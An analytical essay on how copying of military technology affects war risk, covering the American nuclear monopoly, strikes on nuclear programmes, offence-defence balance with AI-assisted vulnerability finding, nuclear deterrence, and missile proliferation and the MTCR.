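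American estimates of how long this would take varied widely. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading science advisers, warned that a capable country might catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might take as long as twenty. Bas and Coe report that by the late 1940s, American intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely date and 1951 or 1952 possible but unlikely.

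The agencies were wrong partly because they knew little about the Soviet programme and did not realize how deeply spies had penetrated their own. Some analysts also believed that the United States had cornered the market in uranium, but the Soviets found stocks in Germany and mined more in the territory they controlled. Chip controls may likewise fail to guarantee a long lead, although advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to mine.

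### Why the United States did not attack

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country not firmly allied with it to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote in a private note, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". The note was probably more an outburst than a plan, but historians have documented serious discussion of preventive war at high levels of his administration.

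The debate over preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and Truman told the country days later that the United States did not believe in preventive war. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for similar remarks.

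Many historians think an attack on the Soviet Union looked too difficult and risky to American leaders. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and in 1947 it had only about a dozen atomic bombs. It did not know enough about Soviet laboratories to destroy them in a limited strike, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Others stress that American leaders thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and that the public would not support one likely to kill millions of civilians.

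Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had time. They point out that the United States greatly strengthened its forces within two years after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. It could have done this from 1946 to 1948 if its leaders had considered war urgent, so its lack of preparation then also needs explaining.

In a version of their model where the chance of copying rises over time, suppose the monopoly gives the United States an 80 percent chance of winning a war, a Soviet bomb would cut this to 50 percent, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per year. With the same discount factor as before, the United States should attack only when the chance of a Soviet bomb in the coming year passes 33 percent. Officials who put the chance at 5 percent for 1949 and 40 percent for 1953 would wait, and an early Soviet success would surprise them. Moscow's secrecy made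 such a surprise more likely.

This explains well why the United States was slow to rearm, but it is less convincing on why there was no war. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five, and Washington knew by then how badly it had misjudged the Soviet pace, yet it did not attack. Bas and Coe treat the test as the moment when power shifted, because the Soviets had delayed it until they had material for more bombs. But a handful of bombs, which Soviet aircraft would have struggled to deliver to American cities, did not immediately create an even balance. The damage a war in Europe would do and the reluctance to start one probably mattered more than Washington's mistake about the date.

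The history better fits the model's other prediction, that a state will demand more once it has the weapon. Moscow had been careful not to provoke a war with the United States while it lacked the bomb. In 1950 it approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of South Korea, and later that year it approved China's entry into the war. The bomb was only one reason for this confidence. American troops had also left South Korea in 1949, and the Communists had just won China's civil war. Still, copying a weapon can contribute to a war between other countries even if the two rivals never fight each other directly.

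### Attacks on weaker states' nuclear programmes

Later leaders were more willing to attack when the target was weak. Bas and Coe argue that fear of nuclear weapons contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967, when neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable bomb. Israel was much closer to one, so in their model Egypt had the stronger reason to attack early. Some historians think Israel read Egyptian troop movements as preparation for a strike on its reactor at Dimona and attacked first to prevent it. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other historians dispute much of this research. Israel also had more familiar reasons to fight, including Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

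Attacks aimed directly at nuclear programmes give clearer evidence.

| Target | Attacker | Immediate cost to the attacker | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No aircraft lost, but wide condemnation | Iraq began a larger secret programme, which ended after the Gulf War of 1991 |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No retaliation | No known attempt to rebuild |
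| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Missile attacks that killed about 30 people in Israel | Heavy damage, but inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium |

In each case the attacker expected to survive any retaliation, which was much less certain for America's allies in 1949. But a state with a weak conventional army can sometimes deter an attack. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Washington negotiated instead, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

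These raids were also much smaller than the decisive war in the model. Bas and Coe left limited attacks out for simplicity, but they note that such an attack would probably do less damage and might need repeating. Its value depends on how long it delays the rival's bomb. Suppose the bomb would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.2 per year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a three-year delay is worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.54. That is enough to justify a raid that reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1, but not a war that reduces it by 1. The Iraqi case suggests that even a successful raid may make the target try harder, which lowers the raid's value.

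Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they had started running, probably years before either country could have built a bomb. This timing does not fit the prediction that a leader will wait until its rival is about to succeed. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, so the best time to attack came well before the danger was imminent.

The table includes only programmes that somebody attacked. Nine countries besides the United States have built nuclear weapons, and no rival launched a major attack on any of their programmes before it succeeded. Strikes may have kept Iraq or Syria from building them too, so looking only at successful programmes may make attacks seem rarer and less effective than they were.

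Bas and Coe chose the Musket Wars, the American monopoly and the Six-Day War to illustrate their model, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often new weapons lead to war. Firearms and the atomic bomb were also exceptionally powerful. A fair test would include the many weapons that spread without much changing the balance of power, and by Bas and Coe's argument most of those should have spread without a preventive war.

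## Whether AI favours attack or defence once rivals share it

In New Zealand, muskets favoured attackers until rival Māori tribes had them too and had rebuilt their forts to withstand gunfire. If AI follows the same course, fast copying could shorten the dangerous period. But if attacking stays easier than defending even when everyone has the same models, copying gives more states the means to attack and a reason to strike first.

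### Four situations

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked two questions about military technology. Does attack or defence have the advantage? And can a state arm for defence in a way that its neighbours recognize as defensive? A line of forts, for instance, can stop an army but cannot cross a border. The answers produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
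|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first | States alarm one another somewhat, but all can often be safe at once |
| **Neighbours can tell them apart** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states get a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

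Jervis thought that defence had the advantage in most periods of history, but that weapons could be used for either attack or defence. Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. They were wrong, and Jervis thought the technology of the time would have let even Germany make itself secure with strong defences. Governments could similarly overestimate how much AI favours attack.

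AI that searches software for flaws can serve either purpose, so the danger depends mainly on which side has the advantage.

### Why military AI is hard to recognize

In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask a related question, whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would have to study code and data closely to detect cheating. AI also runs through so much of a country's economy and armed forces that such an inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Governments could accept nuclear inspections more easily because an inspector at a power station learns little about unrelated military equipment such as tanks.

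AI may also make other weapons harder to recognize. A warship needs visible space for its crew, but a cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles without looking much different.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could choose to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened silos and launched space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware or carry technical markers. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

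Fast copying would weaken such a cartel, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the marker. Rules about hardware, such as ships, would hold up better because hardware can't be downloaded. But a marker only shows that a system is military, so neighbours would still have to guess whether its owner meant to attack.

### More searching can help attackers first and defenders later

Scholars often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change just because both sides spend more. For example, half a wall is of little use because attackers can walk around it, so doubling the spending to complete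 the wall more than doubles its value.

Their model of an invasion works similarly. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers to break through at a point. The attacker can concentrate its troops, but the defender does not know where the attack will come and must spread out. If each army has one unit, 0.8 units break through. If each has two, 1.2 units do. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attack fails everywhere.

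In their model of cyberattacks, attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has missed it. Suppose the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can then expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker searches half as hard | Attacker searches equally hard | Attacker searches twice as hard |
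|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better AI model has the same effect as extra effort spent looking for flaws. If a system has ten flaws, the attacker gains when the model lets both sides find five instead of two, but has none left to exploit when it lets both sides find all ten.

The effect of copying depends on who had the better model first. Suppose there are ten flaws, of which the new model finds eight and older methods find two. If only the defender has the new model, the attacker can expect to find 0.4 usable flaws. This rises to 1.6 once the attacker copies it. But if the attacker had the new model first, the expected number falls from 6.4 to 1.6 when the defender copies it.

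Copying may also help defenders, because two sides running copies of one model should find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, but they note that automated tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which would favour the defender. If each side independently finds five of ten flaws, the attacker can use an average of 2.5 that the defender missed. If four of the attacker's five are also among the defender's five, the attacker can use only one. However, an attacker can retrain its copy to search differently.

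The model has two limits that matter for AI. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders win only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but real defenders still have to write a fix and get people to install it.

### What happened to software in 2026

Firefox's developers showed how much defenders can gain by searching for flaws before attackers do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then helped the team find 271 more flaws, which they fixed in Firefox 150. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

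The jump from 22 to 271 flaws found is good news for Firefox, but it also suggests that earlier searches had missed most of them. Less well-funded software probably still contains many such flaws.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so a skilled reader can work out the flaw from a fix before most users have received the update. Turning fixes into working attacks used to require scarce experts. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model had done similar work by June. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and do the same for Windows, whose code is not public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the model's eight Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours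 to build.

Defenders often cannot install updates quickly because, as Axios explains, companies must test them to avoid crashes, and many updates require shutting systems down. Suppose half of the remaining users install an update each week. If attackers need four weeks to study the update and build an attack, 6 percent of users are still unprotected when the attack is ready, compared with 91 percent if attackers need one day.

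On November 3, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on those flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or closed models bought from illegal resellers. The two statements are compatible because the attackers in the second were using old, familiar weaknesses.

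The agency also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is encouraging, but good practice now has to be more thorough. Suppose an organization has 20 possible ways in and has left four open. A human intruder with time to try five at random has a 72 percent chance of finding an open one. If the organization closes three of the four, the chance falls to 25 percent. An AI agent that tries all 20 will get in unless the organization closes all four.

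Attackers will probably keep the advantage for a while. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet reliable enough. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a later stage in which organizations use AI to find and fix flaws in their software without waiting for the vendor. That would shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but a hospital would need great confidence in an AI's fix before installing it on a patient monitor.

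AI is still getting better at cyberattacks. The NCSC described this improvement on December 1 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

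### Whether the lag gives defenders time

The lag between frontier and open models gives defenders time to find and fix unnoticed flaws. Selected defenders had Mythos Preview for about five months before an open model with similar skills became available. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

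Whether such periods are long enough depends on the defender. Suppose a software company with early access needs 60 days to find and fix flaws in its product, and its customers need another 30 to install the fixes. At the six to seven month lag that Epoch AI measured for hacking skills, they finish about three months before attackers get an equivalent open model. At a two-month lag, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's on familiar tests, they finish a month too late. A factory that can update its machines only once a year is too late in both cases.

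The lag between closed and open models helps defenders much less with flaws whose fixes are already public. Once an open model can turn a fix into an attack within hours, customers who have not installed the fix are exposed, and a better closed model does not make them install it sooner.

Early access can also make one country safer while frightening another. When an American company gives a model to American defenders first, Chinese hospitals and power companies do not get that protection, and the Chinese government has to consider that American intelligence agencies might be using the same model to attack them. Copying gives the lagging country's defenders the same tools, but it also gives those tools to criminals everywhere.

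Even powerful hacking tools might make war less likely if both sides have them. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that generals who suspect a rival has broken into their systems will be less confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, starting a war looks riskier, which Fearon calls "a mild force for peace". If only one side can disable the other's communications and protect its own, that side may be tempted to attack. On this point, imitation that makes rivals equal is better for peace than one side having a lead.

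### Why an even contest can be expensive

Fearon expects AI to favour defence on land because better surveillance and targeting hurt attackers, who have to cross open ground, more than defenders, who can stay hidden. Drones already have this effect in Ukraine. The exceptions are limited but could matter. For instance, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, if the United States had not yet dispersed and hidden them. In that case, an early lead in AI would be useful even if defence had the advantage later.

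If AI pushes the balance towards attack without making attack dominant, the result could be worse than if either attack or defence were dominant. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, they need more weapons to deter each other. When attack and defence are about equally strong, extra weapons most affect who wins, so states that go to war arm most heavily, and their wars tend to be long and destructive. When attack is very strong, war is likely, but it tends to be short and to end the rivalry permanently.

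A simple version of the model illustrates Powell's point that the cost of arms can itself make war more attractive. Suppose two states each have resources of 1 per year and, in peacetime, evenly split disputed issues worth 0.2 per year. The winner of a war gets all of the disputed issues and half of the loser's resources and no longer needs to arm, but the war costs it 0.3 per year from then on. The loser gets nothing. Both states value each year's payoff at 90 percent of the previous year's. If deterrence costs each state 0.1 per year, peace is worth 10 to each, and a state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 73 percent. If deterrence costs 0.4 per year, peace is worth only 7, and the threshold falls to 51 percent.

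Bressler and colleagues illustrate the extreme case of decisive war with the unification of Japan around 1600 and of China in 221 BC, when better armies and siege methods ended long periods of war between small states. They caution that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got a long war instead, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

These examples give little reason for optimism about AI. Two nuclear powers could not fight a war of conquest without heavy losses, and a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid does not remove the rival government. That leaves a contest in which each side keeps spending heavily on attack and defence without gaining lasting safety. Fast copying could make this worse by shortening the advantage each improvement brings.

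### The dispute over nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual roles of attack and defence. A missile shield over a country's cities would let that country attack without fearing retaliation, while submarines carrying missiles keep both sides cautious as long as nobody can find them. AI would threaten a country's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, known as second-strike capability, if it made hidden weapons easy to find or surviving missiles easy to shoot down.

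Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a missile shield is likely to become reliable. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to succeed almost at once, and no government can rehearse it under real conditions. The other side could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its control systems off from outside networks. Even an excellent missile shield might fail, because an attacker could deliver a bomb by other means.

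In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing that such a strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead could then afford dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to track launchers and submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors to stop any missiles that survived the strike.

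To see how much those interceptors matter, suppose each launcher carries one missile, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and failures are independent.

| Launchers the attacker must destroy | Chance that no missile gets through, without a shield | With a shield that stops 90% of surviving missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

The shield makes a strike on a large arsenal look far more feasible, which supports Pimpale's argument. But even with an 82 percent chance of success, the attacker would have almost a one in five chance of losing at least one city. It also could not know that its chances were this good, and one hidden software error might make many of its weapons fail at once. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing for the United States, China and Russia than for states with small arsenals. Fearon considers North Korea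 quite secure with its nuclear weapons, but a state with only 20 launchers would have more reason to worry about a rival's AI.

Pimpale's estimate of costs also looks optimistic. It relies partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, manufacturing and purchased parts would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale expects this because much of the price of specialized parts also comes from design and testing.

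### How copying could protect deterrence

If Pimpale is right about costs, the danger comes from AI cutting costs for only one side. Pimpale supposes that a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so adding missiles costs a tenth as much as stopping them. The next table shows what happens if AI reduces these costs, with the leader building interceptors and the follower building missiles.

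| Leader's costs fall | Follower's costs fall | Leader must spend, per $1 of new missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not at all | $10 |
| Tenfold | Not at all | $1 |
| A hundredfold | Not at all | $0.10 |
| A hundredfold | Tenfold | $1 |
| A hundredfold | A hundredfold | $10 |

Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, which would only bring the cost of the shield level with the cost of the missiles. Either way, if a follower makes the same savings on its missiles, they again become much cheaper than the shield against them.

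Rapid imitation favours the follower because satellites and interceptors take years to build, and a lead of a few months in AI gives the leader little time to exploit its advantage. The follower must still be able to use the copied model in its own weapons industry, and if it has much less compute or factory capacity, some of the gap could remain.

Copying would not make the world more stable if AI made it easier for every power to find weapons than to hide them. Each side might then be able to disarm the other, and in a crisis each would be afraid to wait. Pimpale's argument is about powers with unequal AI, so it doesn't settle whether this will happen. Fearon thinks states can keep hiding their weapons if they work at it.

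Both expect trouble even if nobody gains the ability to disarm a rival. A government that fears for its deterrent may build more warheads, shorten the time for decisions or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely. Keeping a nuclear-armed rival far behind in AI could therefore provoke dangerous changes in that rival's forces long before the lead had any military use.

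### Small groups

Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AI could spread mass-casualty weapons to small groups, which an even balance among states would not prevent. If AI let individuals everywhere make and release deadly, highly infectious germs, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Even one in 100 million would be 80 people.

A government that spreads a disease may infect its own people, and its enemies can retaliate. Small groups mostly lack these reasons for restraint, but they face practical obstacles. Fearon notes that learning how to make a biological or chemical weapon is only the first step. Producing and delivering it on a large scale is hard, and authorities can detect those activities more easily than the learning.

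Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors: the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each successful attack does. They think AI that helps with planning will probably raise the first two, while physical obstacles limit the third. Because the factors multiply, modest increases can combine into a large one. In a hypothetical case where attempts double and the success rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, expected harm quadruples even if each attack does no more damage than before. Kempkey and colleagues are fairly confident about the direction of the change but do not estimate its size, and their conclusions depend on capable models reaching terrorist groups.

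Open weights make that more likely. The owner of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. Nobody can do these things reliably once the model runs on someone else's computer, and nobody can recall it. A longer lag helps here because it gives governments time to prepare vaccines and check who is buying dangerous materials.

Fearon also worries about "mass subversion", in which small groups use AI to run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust between citizens and their government. States also want to use propaganda against one another, so Fearon expects them to cooperate even less on preventing this than on weapons.

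The leading AI states share an interest in keeping mass-casualty weapons from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons even while they threatened each other with their own. Biological weapons would be harder to control, because the research that could produce them also produces medicines and is difficult to monitor.

Rival governments could in principle stay evenly matched without open weights by giving one another controlled access to strong models. But a rival could cut off that access in a crisis, so many governments would still want their own copies.

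## What the spread of missiles did to deterrence and control

About thirty states have ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel within minutes and then coast to the target. Most of these states bought or copied another country's design. Researchers have tested statistically whether missiles lead to more crises, and they can also study the almost forty-year record of an agreement meant to slow their spread.

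### From the V-2 to the Scud and its copies

Germany fired its first V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. Each carried about a tonne of explosive some 300 km and could miss by several kilometres. After the war the United States recruited the chief designer, Wernher von Braun, and more than a hundred colleagues. The Soviet Union took other German engineers and in 1948 flew the R-1, a close copy of the V-2. In August 1957 it tested the first intercontinental missile, the R-7. The American Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958.

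A smaller Soviet missile, which NATO called the Scud, spread much more widely. The Scud-B had a range of 300 km, and from the 1970s Moscow sold it to Egypt, Syria, Libya and Iraq. Egypt passed a few to North Korea around 1980. North Korean engineers took them apart and flew their own version in 1984. According to Wikipedia's *Ballistic missile program of Iran*, Iran obtained its first ballistic missiles that year because it wanted to deter Iraqi Scud attacks and had few modern aircraft.

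North Korea then enlarged the Scud into the Nodong, which could fly more than 1,000 km, and sold it abroad. Pakistan tested a version in April 1998, and Iran tested one that July. By 2017 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were firing Iranian-made missiles at Saudi Arabia. The technology had passed from the Soviet Union through Egypt, North Korea and Iran, and most of these suppliers had first been customers.

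Each step in the spread of missiles took years. The Soviet Union needed about three years after the war to fly its version of the V-2, and North Korea needed about four to fly its version of the Scud. Neighbours therefore had far more time to respond than the roughly two months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the model it matched.

### Why the same weapon can calm or alarm

The earliest intercontinental missiles gave both superpowers a reason to shoot first. The R-7 took many hours to prepare and stood on a huge open launch pad, one of only a handful the Soviet Union had. The first Atlas missiles also stood above ground, and crews had to fuel them before launch. A government that waited for an attack might have lost these missiles, so in a crisis it would have been tempted to launch them first.

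The danger eased when the missiles became harder to destroy, because a government whose missiles would survive an attack could take time to check whether a warning was real. In November 1960 the first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol, and nobody knew how to find it. Minuteman missiles in concrete silos followed in 1962, and the Soviet Union built similar forces later in the decade.

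Better accuracy and multiple warheads partly undid this. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 80 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and its enemy with 20. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo using only 20 missiles, destroy about 96 silos, and still have 80 missiles. Largely for this reason, the United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but the treaty never took effect.

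North and South Korea are in a similar position. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has built accurate conventional missiles and plans to use them to destroy North Korean launchers if an attack seems imminent. North Korea has responded with mobile launchers and solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire sooner after leaving cover. These make its forces harder to destroy, which should reduce the pressure to fire early. But North Korea also passed a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command, so a conventional raid on the leadership could start a nuclear war.

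According to Carnegie Endowment research (2023), an action-reaction pattern between the two Koreas has accelerated the spread of missiles, and nuclear escalation in the region would most probably begin with a conventional war. More missiles can increase or reduce stability. An extra mobile launcher in the North makes a disarming strike less attractive, but the North may become more nervous if the South adds an accurate missile, even one Seoul bought purely for defence.

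### Missiles and crises from 1946 to 2007

In the early 1990s many analysts warned that the spread of missiles would cause more conflict, but hardly anyone had tested this claim. Mettler and Reiter (2013), in *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, collected data on which states had ballistic missiles and which had started international crises between 1946 and 2007. They studied ordered pairs of states, called directed dyads, so India as a possible challenger of Pakistan is a separate case from Pakistan as a possible challenger of India. They used several statistical models to estimate how each side's missiles affected the chance of a crisis, after accounting for other influences.

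The warning was half right. States with missiles were significantly more likely to start crises, but other states were significantly less likely to challenge them. Crises were also less likely to escalate when the target had missiles.

Whether copying makes a pair of states safer therefore depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that, without missiles, each of two states has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a crisis with the other. Missiles double their owner's chance of starting a crisis and halve its chance of becoming a target.

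| Who has missiles | A starts a crisis | B starts a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Only A | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 2% |

With these invented numbers, the risk is highest while only A has missiles, and it returns to its old level when B copies them. But if missiles reduced the chance of becoming a target by only a fifth, the total would rise to 2.8 percent when A got them, and B's copying would raise it further, to 3.2 percent.

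States may buy missiles because they already expect trouble, so dangerous neighbourhoods could produce both missiles and crises. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that a country was more likely to acquire missiles as more of its neighbours had them. Mettler and Reiter tested for this kind of bias and report that it did not affect their findings. However, because countries did not acquire missiles at random, such tests rely on assumptions of their own.

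The study also cannot settle what effect missiles have apart from nuclear weapons, because many of the states with the best missiles also have nuclear warheads, and Mettler and Reiter found that the two interact in complicated ways. The study covers crises rather than wars, and its data end before Iran and others had large numbers of accurate conventional missiles.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

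Seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit exports that could help deliver nuclear weapons. The arrangement is voluntary, and each of its 35 members applies the common guidelines through its own export laws. The strictest rules cover complete missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members refuse to export these by default, and they do not authorize exports of the factories that make them. They review exports of parts and materials with other uses case by case.

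Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, draws on Richard Speier, an American negotiator of the guidelines, to explain the regime's payload and range thresholds. A fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km was the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the regime's founders thought a nuclear war likely. In 1993, after inspectors in Iraq found missile warheads designed for chemical and biological weapons, members extended the rules to missiles that carry lighter loads.

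Spector credits diplomacy based on the MTCR with several successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile programme in 1990, South Africa and Brazil gave up programmes in the following years, and Libya agreed in 2003 to destroy its larger missiles. Most states still have neither powerful missiles nor weapons of mass destruction. Knox's 2017 thesis, which compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles, also concludes that the MTCR slowed their spread.

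Other analysts are much less impressed. An article from the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" and argues that even in the strongest cases the embargo was only a contributing factor. Spector agrees that outside events helped in almost every case. Iraq lost a war, South Africa changed its government, and Eastern European countries wanted to join Western institutions. Some of the successes are also doubtful. Spector's list includes China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but American intelligence agencies later concluded that the missiles had arrived anyway.

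The regime failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea, which all expanded their arsenals while outside it and feared their enemies enough to make large sacrifices. Iran and North Korea also helped each other, and Chinese companies kept supplying both despite Beijing's repeated promises. When a buyer is determined and some supplier is willing, export controls mostly raise the cost of acquiring missiles.

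The higher cost still helped stop Argentina, which had no urgent need for a missile, and it delayed some states that carried on. The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* argues that the surviving programmes advanced slowly enough for neighbours to adjust. The regime therefore probably slowed the spread, mainly by discouraging states that had only a weak interest in missiles. Nobody can say by how many years, because we cannot observe what would have happened without the regime.

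### Precise missiles and cheap drones

For most of their history, conventional ballistic missiles were too inaccurate to be worth much. Engineers describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half of the shots land. The chance that one missile lands within a distance *r* is roughly

1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²).

About half of the Scuds fired at a target land within 500 metres of it. If a Scud has to land within 30 metres to destroy a building, it has a 0.25 percent chance of doing so, and a state would need about 400 of them for each hit. With missiles accurate enough for half to land within 30 metres, it would need two. Accuracy hardly mattered with a nuclear warhead, but it lets states without one hit particular buildings. Iran did this at an American base in Iraq in 2020 with about a dozen missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key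 takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026).

Cheap long-range drones extended this ability further. Iran's Shahed-136 can carry about 50 kg perhaps 2,000 km. That range far exceeds the MTCR's limit, but the payload is only a tenth of what would bring the drone under the strictest rules. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in 2022 and was building its own version by the next year. The United States, the world's strongest military power, also copied the design from the much weaker Iran. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* describes America's LUCAS drone, which entered service in 2025, as a clone of the Shahed.

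Iran's missiles and drones did not deter its enemies from attacking. Israel struck Iran in June 2025 and again, together with the United States, on February 28, 2026. Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations from 2024–2026* (2026) lists fifteen Iranian missile operations in two and a half years, most of them described as retaliation for acts the missiles had failed to prevent. Iran fired about 120 missiles at Israel in April 2024 and more than 1,400 at Israel and other countries in the main phase of the 2026 war.

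Bombing suppressed Iran's missile attacks, which according to CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* fell by 90 percent within a week. Defenders intercepted almost 90 percent of the 650 medium-range missiles fired at Israel, where 24 people died. But the United States used more than half of its THAAD interceptors, mainly to protect Israel, and Iran had perhaps 1,000 medium-range missiles left, according to Breaking Defense. At the same rate of use, stopping those missiles would have taken more than three-quarters of the prewar THAAD stock, and less than half remained.

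The Gulf states, which are closer to Iran, suffered more from drones and short-range missiles. Cancian and Park found in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that nearly 70 percent of the weapons Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil facilities. Such attacks, along with the ability to close the Strait of Hormuz, gave Iran a way to hurt the world economy even though it was badly outmatched.

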